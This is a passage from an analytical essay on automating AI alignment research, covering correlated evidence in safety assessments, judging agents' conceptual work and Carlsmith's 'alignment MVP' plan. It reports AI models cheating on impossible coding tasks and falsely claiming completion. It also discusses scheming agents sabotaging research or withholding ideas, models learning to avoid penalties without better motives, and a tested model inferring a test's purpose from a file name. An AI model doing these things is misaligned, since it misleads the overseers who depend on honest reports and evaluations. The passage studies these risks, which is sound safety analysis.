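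Timing also determines which theory is worth doing. If agents match people at framing in four years, then in the simple model a definition that takes six years to find adds nothing, while one that is ready today can guide four years of automated research. Agents learn from published theory, so publishing it may also help them catch up. Later human framings would then lose value in the model partly because earlier ones had been so useful.

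### Judging what agents produce

Even when agents frame problems well, deciding whether to rely on their conclusions is a further difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues consider a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next is safe. It ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

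One reason is that people have to combine evidence whose errors are related. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the next agent is scheming. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results are uninformative. The probability of scheming becomes

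*0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051*.

That is about fifty times as high, although no paper contains a mistake given its own assumptions. More papers of the same kind would barely reduce the remaining 5%, because nearly all of it comes from the shared theory. To reduce it further, someone has to notice the shared assumption and find a way to test it.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect people to miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", from which the model being tested could infer the test's purpose. Once agents devise their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will spread to all the research that optimises it.

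Current failures are often easy to spot. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. Conceptual omissions are harder to spot. The alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that he can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper is missing a specific important idea, but not a claim that nothing is missing.

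Wentworth illustrates this with two published figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. He believes the 1-millisecond figure measures how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells. Repeating the experiment would give the same result every time, because the error is in how researchers interpreted the measurement. A reviewer who checked only the data would approve the paper.

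Once somebody proposes that explanation, an experiment can probably test it, which would make it normal science by Carlsmith's definition. This addresses the worry that an idea can't be checked, but not the worry that nobody will propose it. Commercial AI research has the same problem, since nobody can verify that a system has proposed the best network design it could. Carlsmith finds such parallels somewhat reassuring because companies have strong reasons to solve problems that block valuable automation.

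A dispute about progress in alignment shows why the missing concept can matter. *Alignment is not solved* reports large improvements during 2025 on automated audits, which it calls a very imperfect measure but the best available. On these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May. Christiano worries that training against bad behaviour may produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid penalties. Audit results would improve whether models had become better aligned or only more careful, so settling the dispute requires a way to tell good motives from careful behaviour, which is the kind of distinction conceptual theory tries to supply.

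Judging a correct result can also take a lot of work. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes an AI-generated solution to one of their own open problems. They suspected it was right, mostly because they had repeatedly questioned AI systems about it, but they found it easier to prove the result themselves than to follow the AI's proof, though knowing which answer to prove helped. Such shortcuts are rarer in alignment theory, because a reader can't always settle a conceptual argument by constructing a proof.

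This evidence is a strong case for better judgement, but a weaker one for human theory. Bowkis and colleagues mainly recommend training agents to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably, either by transfer from tasks that people can grade or by splitting a judgement into easier parts. They also want to test oversight methods by having one team hide errors in a body of research and another look for them. Human theorists have the same weakness as other judges, since their work is often hard to supervise. Theory helps most when it gives reviewers something definite to check, such as an explicit assumption that ten papers share.

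### Automating checkable research first

Carlsmith thinks the order of automation can ease the problem. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could build the MVP first and then have much faster help with the remaining work.

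He would start with empirical alignment research, which people can evaluate about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. Experiments on AI models are also fast, and they give researchers unusually good access to the thing they are studying. Automated researchers would then run large numbers of experiments on how to evaluate work that people can't easily check:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
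- Insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, and test whether AI assistance helps readers to find them.
- Ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ends.
- Build a simulated society, have a model predict its future, and run the simulation to see whether the prediction was right.

Methods that work on these problems could support conceptual research on questions whose answers nobody knows. Carlsmith compares this to building an AI physicist, which wouldn't necessarily require its builders to do much physics. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

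Bowkis and colleagues challenge the assumption that methods that work on practice problems will also work on real ones. A method that helps people check string theory may fail on a safety assessment, and nobody can measure that failure directly without a reliable way to evaluate the assessment. Most sciences would discover and correct such a mistake later, but in alignment, people might discover it only after deploying a dangerous system. Agents could also make conceptual errors from the beginning, since even crisp-looking empirical work has fuzzy parts.

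The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Carlsmith agrees that any argument for trusting an alignment MVP is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk. He also grants that conceptual work helps with strategy and choosing between experiments. They disagree about how much conceptual work has to come before the MVP, and whether people can do that much themselves. If the amount is large, people would need help from the system they were trying to build.

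The evidence supports the start of Carlsmith's sequence. Agents have improved scores on several alignment measures and carried out long series of experiments with little help. Anthropic hopes that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let agents bootstrap to problems that no program can score, but the one method it tried in production training gave no clear benefit. Nobody has shown that automated empirical work makes conceptual work reliable.

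The plan also depends on the agents' honesty. Scheming agents could sabotage their research or withhold their best ideas, and Carlsmith thinks getting good work from them is possible but frightening. The plan could also fail for lack of time, staff or computing power.

### When the human framing is wrong

A human framing can help agents, but it may also keep them from finding a better one. Summaries of standard tests sometimes led auditing agents away from the real fault, and Gusev and Bernal Neira thought their guidance had held their agents back. But a human proposal made no difference on average in Anthropic's August study, where agents were free to abandon it.

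The simple model assumes that people know when to discard a framing, so it misses this danger. If agents always have to use the human framing, its value is *s × (h − r)*, which can be negative. With *s* = 0.9, *h* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5, the value is −0.18. Researchers in a field with a respected but mistaken definition could be in this position for years without realising it, especially if funders and reviewers expected agents to use the definition.

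Trying both framings avoids the loss, and it can make a human framing valuable even when agents are nearly as good. Return to the case in which *h* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.28, and suppose that the two framings are right or wrong independently. The chance that at least one is right is

*1 − (0.7 × 0.72) = 0.496*.

With *s* at 0.9, adding the human framing raises the chance of success by 0.9 × (0.496 − 0.28), or about 0.19, which is more than ten times the 0.018 from the original model. However, people have to recognise which of the two answers is right, and in conceptual work they often can't.

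Assuming independence is also optimistic, since agents learn from the same literature as theorists. If the agents' framing is right only when the human one is too, the gain falls back to 0.018. A theorist may therefore add little by refining the standard definition, which agents would do anyway, and more by developing a serious alternative that agents would probably not have tried.
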